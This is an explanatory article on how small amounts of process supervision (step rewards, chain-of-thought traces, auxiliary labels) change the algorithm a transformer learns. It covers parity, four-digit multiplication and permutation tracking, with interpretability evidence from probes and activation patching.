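# How little process-level supervision is needed to change which algorithm a model learns

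## What it means to supervise a process and to change an algorithm

Process supervision is training feedback on the intermediate steps by which an AI model reaches an answer, while outcome supervision is feedback on the final answer only. A model's learned algorithm is the procedure it carries out internally, after training, to turn an input into an answer. Different algorithms can produce the same answers, so feedback on answers does not always determine which one the model learns. Feedback on steps usually takes more work to provide, since a person or a program has to supply the correct intermediate values or judge each step. Researchers have therefore varied the amount of step feedback, sometimes down to very little, and looked at what changed in the model.

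### Training a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which number in the billions in large models, and training adjusts these weights. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction was. For next-token prediction the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it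 learns.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model holds a list of numbers, its activations, and every layer adds something to that list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other positions. The other part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms what is already at the position. In symbols,

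h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where h(ℓ) is the list of activations after layer ℓ. If the model computes any intermediate results on the way to an answer, they have to sit somewhere in these lists. A single pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of sequential stages. A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps in text before the answer, gets another pass for every token it writes and can read its earlier results back.

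After first training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further. Fine-tuning trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) summarize this as guess-and-check in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*.

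### Outcome supervision and four forms of process supervision

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task, grade-school arithmetic problems. Its process-based feedback included both human-written solutions for the model to imitate and human judgments of steps the model had written. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines process supervision more narrowly, as rewarding each correct step. The broader definition is more useful for asking how little feedback is enough, because it covers four forms that researchers have tried.

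Step-level reward is a grade for each step the model produces. The grades may come from a person, a program or a process reward model, which is a second model trained to grade steps. They can locate a mistake in the middle of a solution even when the final answer is right. They do not show the model the correct step, so the model must already produce good steps some of the time for training to reward them.

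Chain-of-thought annotation adds a trace, a written record of the intermediate steps, to each training example. The model learns to reproduce the trace token by token before giving the answer.

Auxiliary structural labels are correct values of some intermediate quantity in the computation. The developer trains the model on the loss on the answer plus some multiple of an auxiliary loss on that quantity. The model need not write the quantity out, since the auxiliary loss can act directly on its activations. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) is a borderline case between auxiliary labels and chain-of-thought annotation, because its loss includes the prediction error on every intermediate state, but the model also generates those states one after another.

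A rationale gives a reason for the answer and doesn't have to be a step in a sequence. It might name the part of the input that determines the answer. Suppose every object labelled "yes" in the training data is both red and round. The labels fit a rule about colour as well as a rule about shape, and a few notes reading "because it is round" would distinguish between the two rules.

### Two procedures for the parity of a string

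The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones and even otherwise. One way to find it is to read from left to right and keep a running parity, which starts as even and flips at each 1. Another is to count the ones and look up the count in a table of which counts are odd. Suppose a model trains only on four-bit strings, so that its table covers only the counts 0 to 4.

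| String | Running parity after each bit | Count of ones | Answer from running parity | Answer from the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | odd | odd |
| 0110 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | even | even |
| 1111 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | even | even |
| 111011 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | odd | no entry |

The two procedures give the same answer on all sixteen four-bit strings, so no amount of outcome supervision on those strings can favour one over the other. Which one the model learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and the details of training.

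Something close to this happens in practice. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on random strings of 100 symbols. Their best parity models were more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind, but accuracy fell when the proportion of ones moved away from one half. About 998 in every 1,000 random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a model that counts has almost no chance to learn how to handle a count of 20 or 80. Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of ones and found the errors at counts that were rare in training, as we would expect if the models were counting.

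These models were trained to output the correct running parity at every position, but they seem to have learned to count anyway. A model can find each running parity by counting the ones up to that point, without using the previous parity. In the same experiments, models stayed accurate on unusual counts and longer strings when they were trained to write out the states and take them back as input, with attention biased towards recent tokens. So training on correct intermediate values isn't enough to determine how a model computes them. It also matters whether the model has to use them to compute later ones.

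Liu and colleagues call any solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the task has steps. Some of these shortcuts are right on every input, so counting is not in itself a mistake. The shortcuts that matter for supervision are procedures that give right answers on the training distribution but fail beyond it.

### Four levels of evidence

Evidence that feedback changed a model can come from the model's answers, its written steps, its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs or its internal mechanism.

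Final answers are the easiest part of a model's output to check, but they give the least information about its procedure. Uesato and colleagues found that models trained with feedback on final answers alone, apart from five worked examples in the prompt, got 23.5% of test problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for models that imitated human-written solutions. Judged by final answers alone, the kind of feedback hardly mattered.

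The results for the written steps were different. Among solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained models and 11.4% of those from the models that had imitated whole solutions. These measurements are noisy. The figures fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both annotators had to see the error, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough. Even better annotation would not show how the model reached its answer, because the written steps are themselves output. A model may work out an answer in its layers and write a derivation that played no part in it, or it may carry out steps in its layers that it leaves out of the text.

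Testing a model out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish procedures that agree in training. These tests are most informative when the rival procedures would produce different errors, as with the rare counts above. Failure on longer inputs alone is less informative. When Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the position numbers during training, their transformers handled longer strings better, though still not perfectly, so part of the original failure came from unfamiliar positions rather than from counting.

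Some procedures agree on every possible input. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives the example of doubling a number and then adding two, 2x + 2, and adding one and then doubling, 2(x + 1). No test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. On the usual account, the difference lies in the network's internal mechanism: it implements the first procedure only if some part of it corresponds to 2x, and the second only if some part corresponds to x + 1.

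Morrison doubts that most networks have parts that match up so neatly, and proposes identifying a network's algorithm by how fast it learns related tasks. A network that computes 2(x + 1) should need only one adjustment to reach 4(x + 1), but two to reach 4x + 2. Morrison trained two small networks with identical designs but different starting weights on the outputs of 2x + 2. One was quicker to learn tasks of the form 4x + 4, and the other was quicker with 4x + 2. Whether learning speed defines an algorithm is open to dispute, and the parts-based account remains the standard one in interpretability research. Still, if starting weights alone can produce such a difference, then a difference between one supervised model and one unsupervised model proves little about the effect of supervision, and a convincing comparison needs several training runs of each.

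### Probing and activation patching

Most of the evidence about internal mechanism comes from two tools. The first is the probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from another model's activations. The simplest kind makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. To look for running parity, a researcher would freeze the transformer's weights, record its activations on many strings, fit the probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the quantity in a form the probe can extract.

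A probe that recovers a quantity from a model does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work had largely assumed it did. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this assumption by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 82.4% for the same type of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. In a related comparison, replacing these with random ones lowered probe accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%.

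A probe can also learn the quantity on its own, even if the model does not hold it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which probes reached 97.5% accuracy on a real linguistic property and 91.9% on labels randomly assigned to words. This is why researchers are advised to keep probes simple and to report their accuracy on random labels. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that the model lacks the quantity, since the model may hold it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

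Activation patching tests for use. It replaces some of the activations on one input with those from another input and checks whether the answer changes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe the usual arrangement, which takes a "clean" input and a "corrupted" one with a different correct answer. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted input, inserts chosen activations from the clean run, and measures how far the output moves back:

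(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

LD is the log probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A result near 1 means the inserted activations restored the clean answer, and a result near 0 means they made no difference.

For example, this can separate two procedures for computing parity. Suppose the clean string is 1011, which is odd, and the corrupted string is 0011, which is even, so they differ only in the first bit. The model runs on the corrupted string, but with the clean activations inserted at the third position, at a layer where a left-to-right computation would have reached that position. If the model keeps a running parity, the third position holds the parity of the first three bits, so the answer should switch back to odd. If the last position instead adds up all the bits, the third position contributes only its own bit, which is 1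 in both strings, so the answer should stay even.

Real models are rarely this simple. Barez and colleagues point out that the same information may travel by several routes, so an intervention that has no effect does not prove that the model doesn't use a quantity. The components that researchers identify for a behaviour typically account for 60–80% of the variation in it. Li and colleagues used both tools to distinguish two algorithms for tracking permutations. They treat a matching pattern as necessary for an algorithm but not sufficient to prove it, so patching can rule out a candidate more firmly than it can confirm one.

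The two tools sometimes give different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, the probe gave good readings and an intervention along a single direction in the activations worked. In part of the other model, BAGEL, the probe was also informative, but neither changing the activations along one direction nor removing a larger set of directions had a selective effect, probably because the information there was bound up with the model's general abilities.

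### Five meanings of "little"

Experiments on small amounts of process supervision measure the amount in different ways.

- The share of examples with steps. Tsilivis and colleagues mixed parity examples that contained every running parity with examples that gave only the answer, and varied the proportion.
- The share of steps labelled. In one of their experiments Liu and colleagues revealed each state with a fixed probability. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a regular version, with a label at every k-th step; once k is as large as the number of steps, only outcome supervision is left.
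- The number of different quantities labelled. For parity, the running parity may be the only one. Long multiplication offers several, among them partial products and carries, and a developer can label one and ignore the others.
- The total count of labels. Uesato and colleagues trained their grader of steps on 9,856 step labels. PRM800K, a later collection from OpenAI, has 800,000, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025).
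- The stretch of training in which the model receives the labels. Li and colleagues gave some models a preliminary task and then dropped it before the main training began.

An amount of supervision that is small by one of these measures can be very large by another. In the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, 50,000 updates with 256 sequences each use 12.8 million sequences in total. If a quarter of them contain steps and each string has 50 bits, the model sees about 160 million running parities, more than 16,000 times the number of step labels that Uesato and colleagues collected. A program generated the parities at almost no cost, while people had to supply the step labels.

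A count of labels can overstate the human effort behind them. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, annotators marked only the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so the 9,856 labels came from judgments on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The effort of oversight depends on the number of such judgments and the time each one takes. The share of examples with steps instead affects how much of the training signal still rewards a model for getting the answer some other way.

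## Multiplication: supervising one running sum per digit

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) raised a small transformer's accuracy at multiplying two four-digit numbers from about 1% to 99% by labelling only one kind of intermediate value in long multiplication. Four-digit by four-digit multiplication was the simplest case in which training on answers alone failed and training with intermediate steps succeeded. The transformer had two layers with four attention heads each and started from random weights, so the labels could not have elicited an existing ability to multiply.

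When first trained on 80,800 products with outcome supervision only, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. Accuracy levelled off after 13 passes through the training data and was no higher after 60. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, so a shortage of layers doesn't explain the failure.

### The running sum

Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units, a₁ and b₁ the tens, and so on. The digits of the product are c₀, c₁, c₂ and upwards. Bai and colleagues describe long multiplication column by column:

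- Column sum: sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k
- Running sum: ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁
- Digit of the product: cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, the last digit of the running sum
- Carry: rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋, what remains of the running sum without its last digit

The first column has no incoming carry, so r₋₁ = 0. For 12 × 34, the digits are a₀ = 2, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3.

| Column k | Column sum sₖ | Carry in | Running sum ĉₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
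|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 408.

A product of two four-digit numbers has eight columns, and the middle ones are the hardest. Column 3 adds up four products, and its incoming carry depends on all the columns to its right. In general, every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k can affect digit cₖ. The running sum combines their effects into one number, from which the model can get both the current digit and the carry for the next.

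For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the eight running sums are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. Their last digits already appear in the answer, so the labels add only the carries: 0, 1, 1, 4, 2, 1 and 4. The last column never has a carry out. A running-sum label therefore adds little information to the answer, but it provides the carry at the position where the model needs it.

### Writing the steps and then removing them

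Bai and colleagues found their successful procedure by studying a model trained with implicit chain of thought, a method that trains a model to write out its steps and then removes them. An early version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one model on the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber instead removed the written steps gradually.

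With its digits reversed, their trace for 12 × 34 is "8 4 + 0 6 3", which stands for 48 + 360. The model first learns to write this trace followed by the answer. Training then drops the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign, until the model has to go straight from the question to the answer. If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the trace, the loss after removing the first s tokens is

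−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

Deng and colleagues applied gradual removal to GPT-2 Small (117 million weights). The model got 29% of four-digit products right after answers-only training and 100% after gradual removal. For nine-digit numbers, the figures were 0% and 99%. Success depended heavily on the removal schedule. On seven-digit numbers, training succeeded when they removed eight tokens per pass through the data but failed to converge at 16. Removing tokens from the end of the trace instead of the beginning worked much worse. On nine-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random seed, and one succeeded while the other failed.

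Bai and colleagues used the same method on their two-layer transformer, which reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 new products. Memorization can't explain this, because the 80,800 training examples cover about one in a thousand of the possible four-digit products. But they trained and tested the model only on four-digit numbers, so we don't know what it would do with longer ones.

Full process supervision early in training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the same procedure once its written steps are gone. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed the written steps from models that add numbers modulo n, running each setting with 30 random seeds. Models that still wrote their steps did almost as well on inputs with unusual totals as on familiar ones. Models that had lost their steps often scored above 95% on familiar inputs, but far fewer did so on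 unusual totals. In two plotted runs, out-of-distribution accuracy fell progressively as more of the written steps were removed.

### A loss on the running sum

The second successful method needed no written steps. Bai and colleagues took two attention heads in layer 2 and attached a small linear predictor to the output of each. At every position where the model is about to produce a digit of the product, each predictor estimates the running sum for that digit:

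zₖ⁽ʰ⁾ = wₕ · (output of head h at the position for digit k)

Here wₕ is a list of weights that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The auxiliary loss is the squared error of these estimates, averaged over the two heads and eight digits:

L_aux = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (zₖ⁽ʰ⁾ − ĉₖ)²

The total loss is L = L_LM + λ L_aux, where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss and λ weights the auxiliary loss. The gradient of the auxiliary loss passes through the heads into everything below them, so the first layer has to make the running sum available in the second.

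| Training | Layers | Step feedback on each example | Products right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2 | none | about 1% |
| Answers only | 12 | none | about 1% |
| Implicit chain of thought | 2 | a trace of 46 tokens, shortened by 8 per pass | 100% |
| Running-sum loss | 2 | 8 numbers | 99% |

The supervision in the last row consists of one kind of quantity, with eight numbers for each of the 80,800 examples. That makes 646,400 labels, which training reuses on each pass through the data. The traces for implicit chain of thought contain about 3.7 million tokens before removal starts. A short program can generate either the labels or the traces, so the advantage of the labels is that someone has to specify less of the procedure, rather than that they save annotation time.

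### Evidence about the mechanism

Bai and colleagues tracked each digit's loss and gradient size during training. With answers only, the model quickly learned c₀, c₁ and c₇, and later c₂, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. By then these four digits were the only remaining source of error, and so of gradient, yet their losses stayed flat. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights do not improve. With the running-sum loss, the model again learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, but then learned the remaining digits from the outside in, ending with c₅.

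They also changed single digits of the factors and measured how the model's scores for each digit of the product changed. In the answers-only model, the scores for the middle digits did not respond to some of the input digits those digits depend on, but in the implicit chain-of-thought model they did. Consistent with this, linear probes on layer 2 predicted the running sum with much smaller errors from the implicit chain-of-thought model than from the answers-only model.

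The attention patterns suggest how the successful model combines the right digits. Each head in layer 1 attends to one pair of digits, aᵢ and bⱼ, which lets the model compute their product and store it at the current position. Bai and colleagues call this caching. Heads in layer 2 then retrieve the products from those earlier positions. The digit c₂, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus any carry from the lower columns. Layer 1 attends to a₂ and b₀ at the position of b₀, and to the other two pairs at the position of b₂. At the position of c₀, it attends to the digits of a₁b₀ and a₀b₁, which determine most of the carry. When the model is about to produce c₂, two heads in layer 2 attend to these positions. The links form a shallow tree with digits at the bottom and one digit of the product at the top.

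The model trained with the running-sum loss also developed such a tree. Bai and colleagues describe its mechanism as "similar (but not necessarily exact)". One of its layer 2 heads attended directly to all the digits that could affect the current column, a pattern they mention only for this model.

This comparison is weaker than the rest of their evidence because it relies on attention patterns alone, which show the positions a head reads from but not what the model does with the information. A probe would not have helped much, since training had already made the running sum readable from two heads. Activation patching could have tested whether the model uses the sum, but Bai and colleagues did not report any. They do show that the labels changed the model's answers and which positions its heads attend to, and that both successful models gather digit pairs in a similar way.

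### Fewer labels

This is a small amount of supervision by most measures, but Bai and colleagues labelled every example. They did not test labelling only half or a tenth of them, and neither did the later work on multiplication described below. Bai and colleagues' result shows that supervising one quantity per digit is sufficient, but not the smallest share of examples that would need these labels.

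Two experiments on other tasks varied how much of each example was labelled. *ORION* (2026) varied both how many steps carried a label and how many labels were wrong. A model trained without these labels was 95.2% accurate on familiar problems and 9.5% on larger ones. The results suggested that matching labels to the true state mattered more than labelling every step, though the test used a single random seed. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a transformer's probe score stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 as the share of labelled positions rose from 2% to 100%. When only query positions carried labels, the score was 0.73, despite far more labels than in the 2% condition.

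Both results suggest that what is labelled and where can matter more than the number of labels, and on graph search, labelling every step can do harm. They do not establish that labelling 2% of the running sums would be enough for multiplication, because both concern other tasks and the second measured only what a probe could decode.

### Whether distance is the obstacle

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of answers-only training to long-range dependencies. In their account, a middle digit of the product depends on many digits scattered across the input, and gradient descent on answers doesn't lead the transformer to connect them. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) disputes this, arguing that the dependencies are long only because the numbers are laid out in a line and the model has to process them in a fixed number of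 layers. Someone multiplying on paper works with a couple of digits and a carry at a time.

Wei arranges two binary numbers in a grid in which cell (i, j) contains aᵢbⱼ. At every step, values move diagonally towards the first column. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder of its value after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. Each cell needs information only from itself and its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. When applied repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits.

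This shows convincingly that a local procedure exists, but it is much less convincing as an objection to Bai and colleagues' experiment. Wei's grid contains every product aᵢbⱼ from the start, whereas Bai and colleagues' transformer had to find the right pairs of digits and multiply them. Wei's network also received far more process supervision. It was trained to predict the correct next state of the whole grid from random points in the computation, and it never had to learn from final answers alone. Wei tested only binary multiplication, where the carries are simpler than in decimal. Transformers given the same grid and training predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to apply the rule repeatedly to numbers larger than those in training.

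Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products, using ordinary decimal numbers and no intermediate labels. When they wrote the digits without spaces, the model got 1% of products right. With a space between each digit and the next, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78%. They argue that the spaces help because a model predicts each digit from the position before it, and without spaces that position also has to represent the previous digit. They have not yet ruled out other explanations, such as the extra computation that additional positions allow.

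They also used activation patching to test whether the model works with carries. They paired examples that nearly always had the same column sum but different incoming carries, and copied the activations at the space before a digit from one example into the other. When they did this for column 3 after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to the one implied by the copied carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums matched, the activations could have held either the carry alone or the carry plus the column sum, which is the running sum that Bai and colleagues labelled. In columns 4 and 5, the model first assembled the carry at a neighbouring position and then passed it on, so it did not use the same procedure for every digit.

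Earlier models had also learned multiplication from answers. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports nearly perfect accuracy on multiplying numbers of up to five digits after padding the numbers with zeros and reversing the digits of the product. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports 99.9% accuracy after reversing the answers, adding layers and increasing the share of simple examples.

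So the general claim that transformers can't learn multiplication from answers is wrong. Distance alone is also a poor explanation, since adding spaces helps even though it moves the digits further apart. But Bai and colleagues' comparison still holds for their own setup, where adding the running-sum loss raised accuracy from 1% to 99% with the same small model, training examples and number format. The running sum also looks like a good quantity to supervise, because a model that learned from answers alone turned out to rely on either it or the carry. The labels seem to have compensated for a number format that made this quantity hard for the model to find. Whether spaces alone would be enough for a two-layer model trained on 80,800 examples is untested. Satariyan and colleagues used about twelve times as many examples and deliberately included more products with many carries.

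### Labels that the model can bypass

Labelling an intermediate quantity doesn't always help a model as much as it did here. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that carry out intermediate steps as lists of activations instead of words. Such a model feeds each of these latent steps back in as input before computing the next, which in principle lets it reason without writing anything. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 385,620 grade-school word problems and compared several kinds of feedback.

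| Feedback | Problems right |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no latent steps | 18.7% |
| Answers only, six latent steps | 18.3% |
| Answers, plus a loss for reconstructing each written step from its latent step | 18.2% |
| Written steps, replaced by latent steps one at a time | 31.2% |
| The same, plus the reconstruction loss | 34.9% |
| The same, with two latent vectors per step | 39.1% |
| Written chain of thought throughout | 43.1% |

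With outcome supervision alone, the latent steps didn't help. The gradient from the answer mostly reached the first step and was weak at the others. The reconstruction loss gave every step its own training signal, but this didn't help either. According to Chen and colleagues, the model stored just enough information in each step to satisfy that loss and still computed its answer without using that information.

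The successful method resembles implicit chain of thought. It starts by replacing the first written step with a latent one while the model still has to write the later steps, so the latent step has to contain whatever the next steps require. Each following stage makes the next written step latent too. As with Deng and colleagues' method, details of the training procedure mattered. Chen and colleagues reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps averages of past gradients, at every stage. Without these resets, accuracy was 24.7% instead of 31.2%.

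The reconstruction loss and the running-sum loss are both auxiliary losses on internal activations, but only the running-sum loss worked without further help. The most likely reason is that its labelled quantity is closer to the answer. The last digit of the running sum is the digit the model has to produce at that position, so a model that has the running sum needs only one more operation. In a word problem, the first step may be several calculations away from the answer, and a model can store it without learning to use it. Similarly, the parity models of Liu and colleagues output correct running parities but apparently found each one by counting.

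Supervising steps also beat supervising only answers in other settings. Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model, scored 33.8% with latent steps under outcome supervision, 33.0% without latent steps, and 60.2% with a written chain of thought. On ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, the answers-only models scored 78.6% with or without latent steps, written reasoning scored 80.8%, and staged replacement scored 97.4%.

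In the main experiments, however, the "answers only" models did have some process supervision, because they all started from a version of GPT-2 that had already trained on full written solutions for 11 passes through the data. That training did not carry over to the latent steps when only answers were rewarded. The successful method used the written steps of every training problem, so its advantage came from how it used them in training, not from needing fewer of them.

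## Tracking permutations: a preliminary task selects one of two algorithms

Li and colleagues trained transformers to track the order of a set of objects through repeated shuffles, and gave the correct order as a label after every shuffle. Even with these labels, the models learned one of two algorithms, and two runs that differed only in the order of the training examples sometimes produced different ones. Training a model first on a simpler task, whose answer was a single bit, could determine which algorithm it learned.

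### Shuffled objects and their parity

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. The model reads a series of permutations and has to give the order of the objects after each one, like someone following shuffled cups on a table. The task used either three objects, which have six possible orders, or five, which have 120. In this example, the objects start in the order ABC.

| Step | Rearrangement | Order afterwards | Swaps in this step | Parity so far |
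|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap positions 1 and 2 | BAC | 1 | odd |
| 2 | Move the last object to the front | CBA | 2 | odd |
| 3 | Swap positions 2 and 3 | CAB | 1 | even |
| 4 | Swap positions 1 and 2 | ACB | 1 | odd |

Different series of swaps can produce the same order, but for any order the number of swaps is either always odd or always even. Whether it is odd or even is the parity of the permutation. With three objects, ACB, BAC and CBA are odd, while ABC, BCA and CAB are even, so knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders. A model only needs to count the odd rearrangements so far to find the parity. After step 4 there have been three (steps 1, 3 and 4), so the parity is odd. This is the same problem as finding the parity of a string of bits, with a 1 for every odd rearrangement and a 0 for every even one.

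Researchers study this task because they can convert many other problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, into tracking five objects. Tracking three objects is easier in theory, and Li and colleagues describe a procedure for it that needs the same number of layers for sequences of any length. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects over arbitrarily long sequences.

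### Two ways to combine the steps

A person would probably update the order one step at a time. A transformer that did this would need another layer for each additional step, because a position can read only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. Pythia-160M, the main model in the experiments, has 12 layers, but the sequences had 100 steps.

The associative algorithm avoids this by merging neighbouring rearrangements before applying them. In the example, steps 1 and 2 together swap positions 1 and 3, and steps 3 and 4 together move the last object to the front. Applying these two merged rearrangements in order gives ABC → CBA → ACB, the correct final order.

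In a transformer, all positions can do this at once. After the first layer, each position holds the combined effect of the latest two rearrangements, after the second layer the latest four, and after the third the latest eight. If h(t, ℓ) is the combined rearrangement at position t after layer ℓ, then

h(t, ℓ) = h(t − 2^(ℓ−1), ℓ−1) · h(t, ℓ−1),

where the dot means "followed by". The number of rearrangements doubles with every layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps.

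In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers work out the parity at every position by counting odd rearrangements, which takes a fixed number of layers. Later layers find the rest of the answer by merging, as in the associative algorithm. For three objects, Li and colleagues found that the models' activations grouped the six orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order. A model might pair the orders that differ by a swap of the first two positions: ABC with BAC, CAB with ACB, and BCA with CBA. In the example, merging would narrow the answer to CAB or ACB, and the odd parity would then select ACB. The pairings varied from model to model.

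### Telling the algorithms apart

To distinguish the algorithms, Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching in which the clean and corrupted sequences differ only in their first rearrangement. At a chosen layer, they replaced the corrupted run's activations with the clean ones from the start of the sequence up to some position. The number of positions they had to replace to recover the clean answer depends on the algorithm.

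With the associative algorithm, restoring the first position is enough before the first layer. After that layer, a longer stretch of positions must be restored in the four-step example, because the last position gets the effect of step 1 from position 2, which has already combined the first two steps. In longer sequences, the stretch that must be restored roughly doubles with each layer.

The parity-associative algorithm gives the same pattern if the clean and corrupted sequences have the same parity. If the parities differ, the pattern changes once the early layers have computed the parity. The last position then holds the parity of the corrupted sequence, so restoring earlier positions produces an order with the wrong parity. In the models that showed this change, it came at around layers 3 to 5.

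Probe results were consistent with this. In both kinds of model, the accuracy of a probe for the current order rose roughly exponentially with depth. In parity-associative models, a second probe could read the parity in the early layers, well before the first probe could read the full order. Around layer 2, the first probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if only the parity were available, because three orders share each parity.

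In associative models, a linear probe could detect the parity only at the last layer or not at all. But these models still gave the correct order, which determines the parity, so they must have contained parity information that the probe did not detect.

The algorithms also perform differently on sequences longer than the 100 steps used in training. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to about the training length and then dropped steeply. Li and colleagues recorded the lengths at which accuracy on the exact order and accuracy on its parity fell below 98%. In associative models the two lengths were the same. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right, and they generally failed on the order at shorter lengths than associative models did.

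Attention patterns supported the distinction. Parity-associative models had heads in their early layers that attended mainly to odd rearrangements, which is useful for counting them. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 3% for any head in an associative model. None of the models appeared to go through the steps one by one or to use the procedure for three objects that needs a fixed number of layers.

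### The same labels, two outcomes

For each number of objects, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 rearrangements and used 900,000 of them for training. Every rearrangement had a label for the resulting order, so each of the 20 passes through the training data included 90 million labels. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, some starting from random weights and others already trained on ordinary text. The experiments used up to 12 different orders of the training data.

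| Models | Training before the permutation task | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None, or ordinary text | Roughly half each |
| Pythia | Ordinary text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia | None | Mostly parity-associative |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | Documents generated from topics | Always associative |
| GPT-2 and Pythia | Parity only | Parity-associative |
| Pythia | Ordinary text, then parity only | Consistently parity-associative |
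| Control models | Random documents | Same proportions as without them |

The first three rows show that the state labels did little to determine which algorithm a model learned. Even though the labels were as dense as possible, model family and starting weights had a large effect on the algorithm, while model size had hardly any. Sometimes reordering the training data was enough to change the algorithm.

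Both algorithms can give the correct order at all 100 positions, so the labels cannot distinguish between them. Like the parity models of Liu and colleagues, the model does not have to use one labelled state to compute the next, so each label is in effect an outcome label for a shorter sequence. Dense labels may still be necessary for the model to learn the task at all, as *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports for transformers trained on permutations written as computer code.

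The difference between the algorithms appears early in training. Models that end up with the parity-associative algorithm first learn the parity over the full 100 steps and only then the exact order. Associative models learn both together and tend to reach a lower loss sooner.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent the parity-first pattern by starting with short sequences, where they expected parity to be less useful. They trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 steps, then 25, 50 and 100. This had no obvious effect. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. After training on 25 steps, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two associative models could already handle 50 steps.

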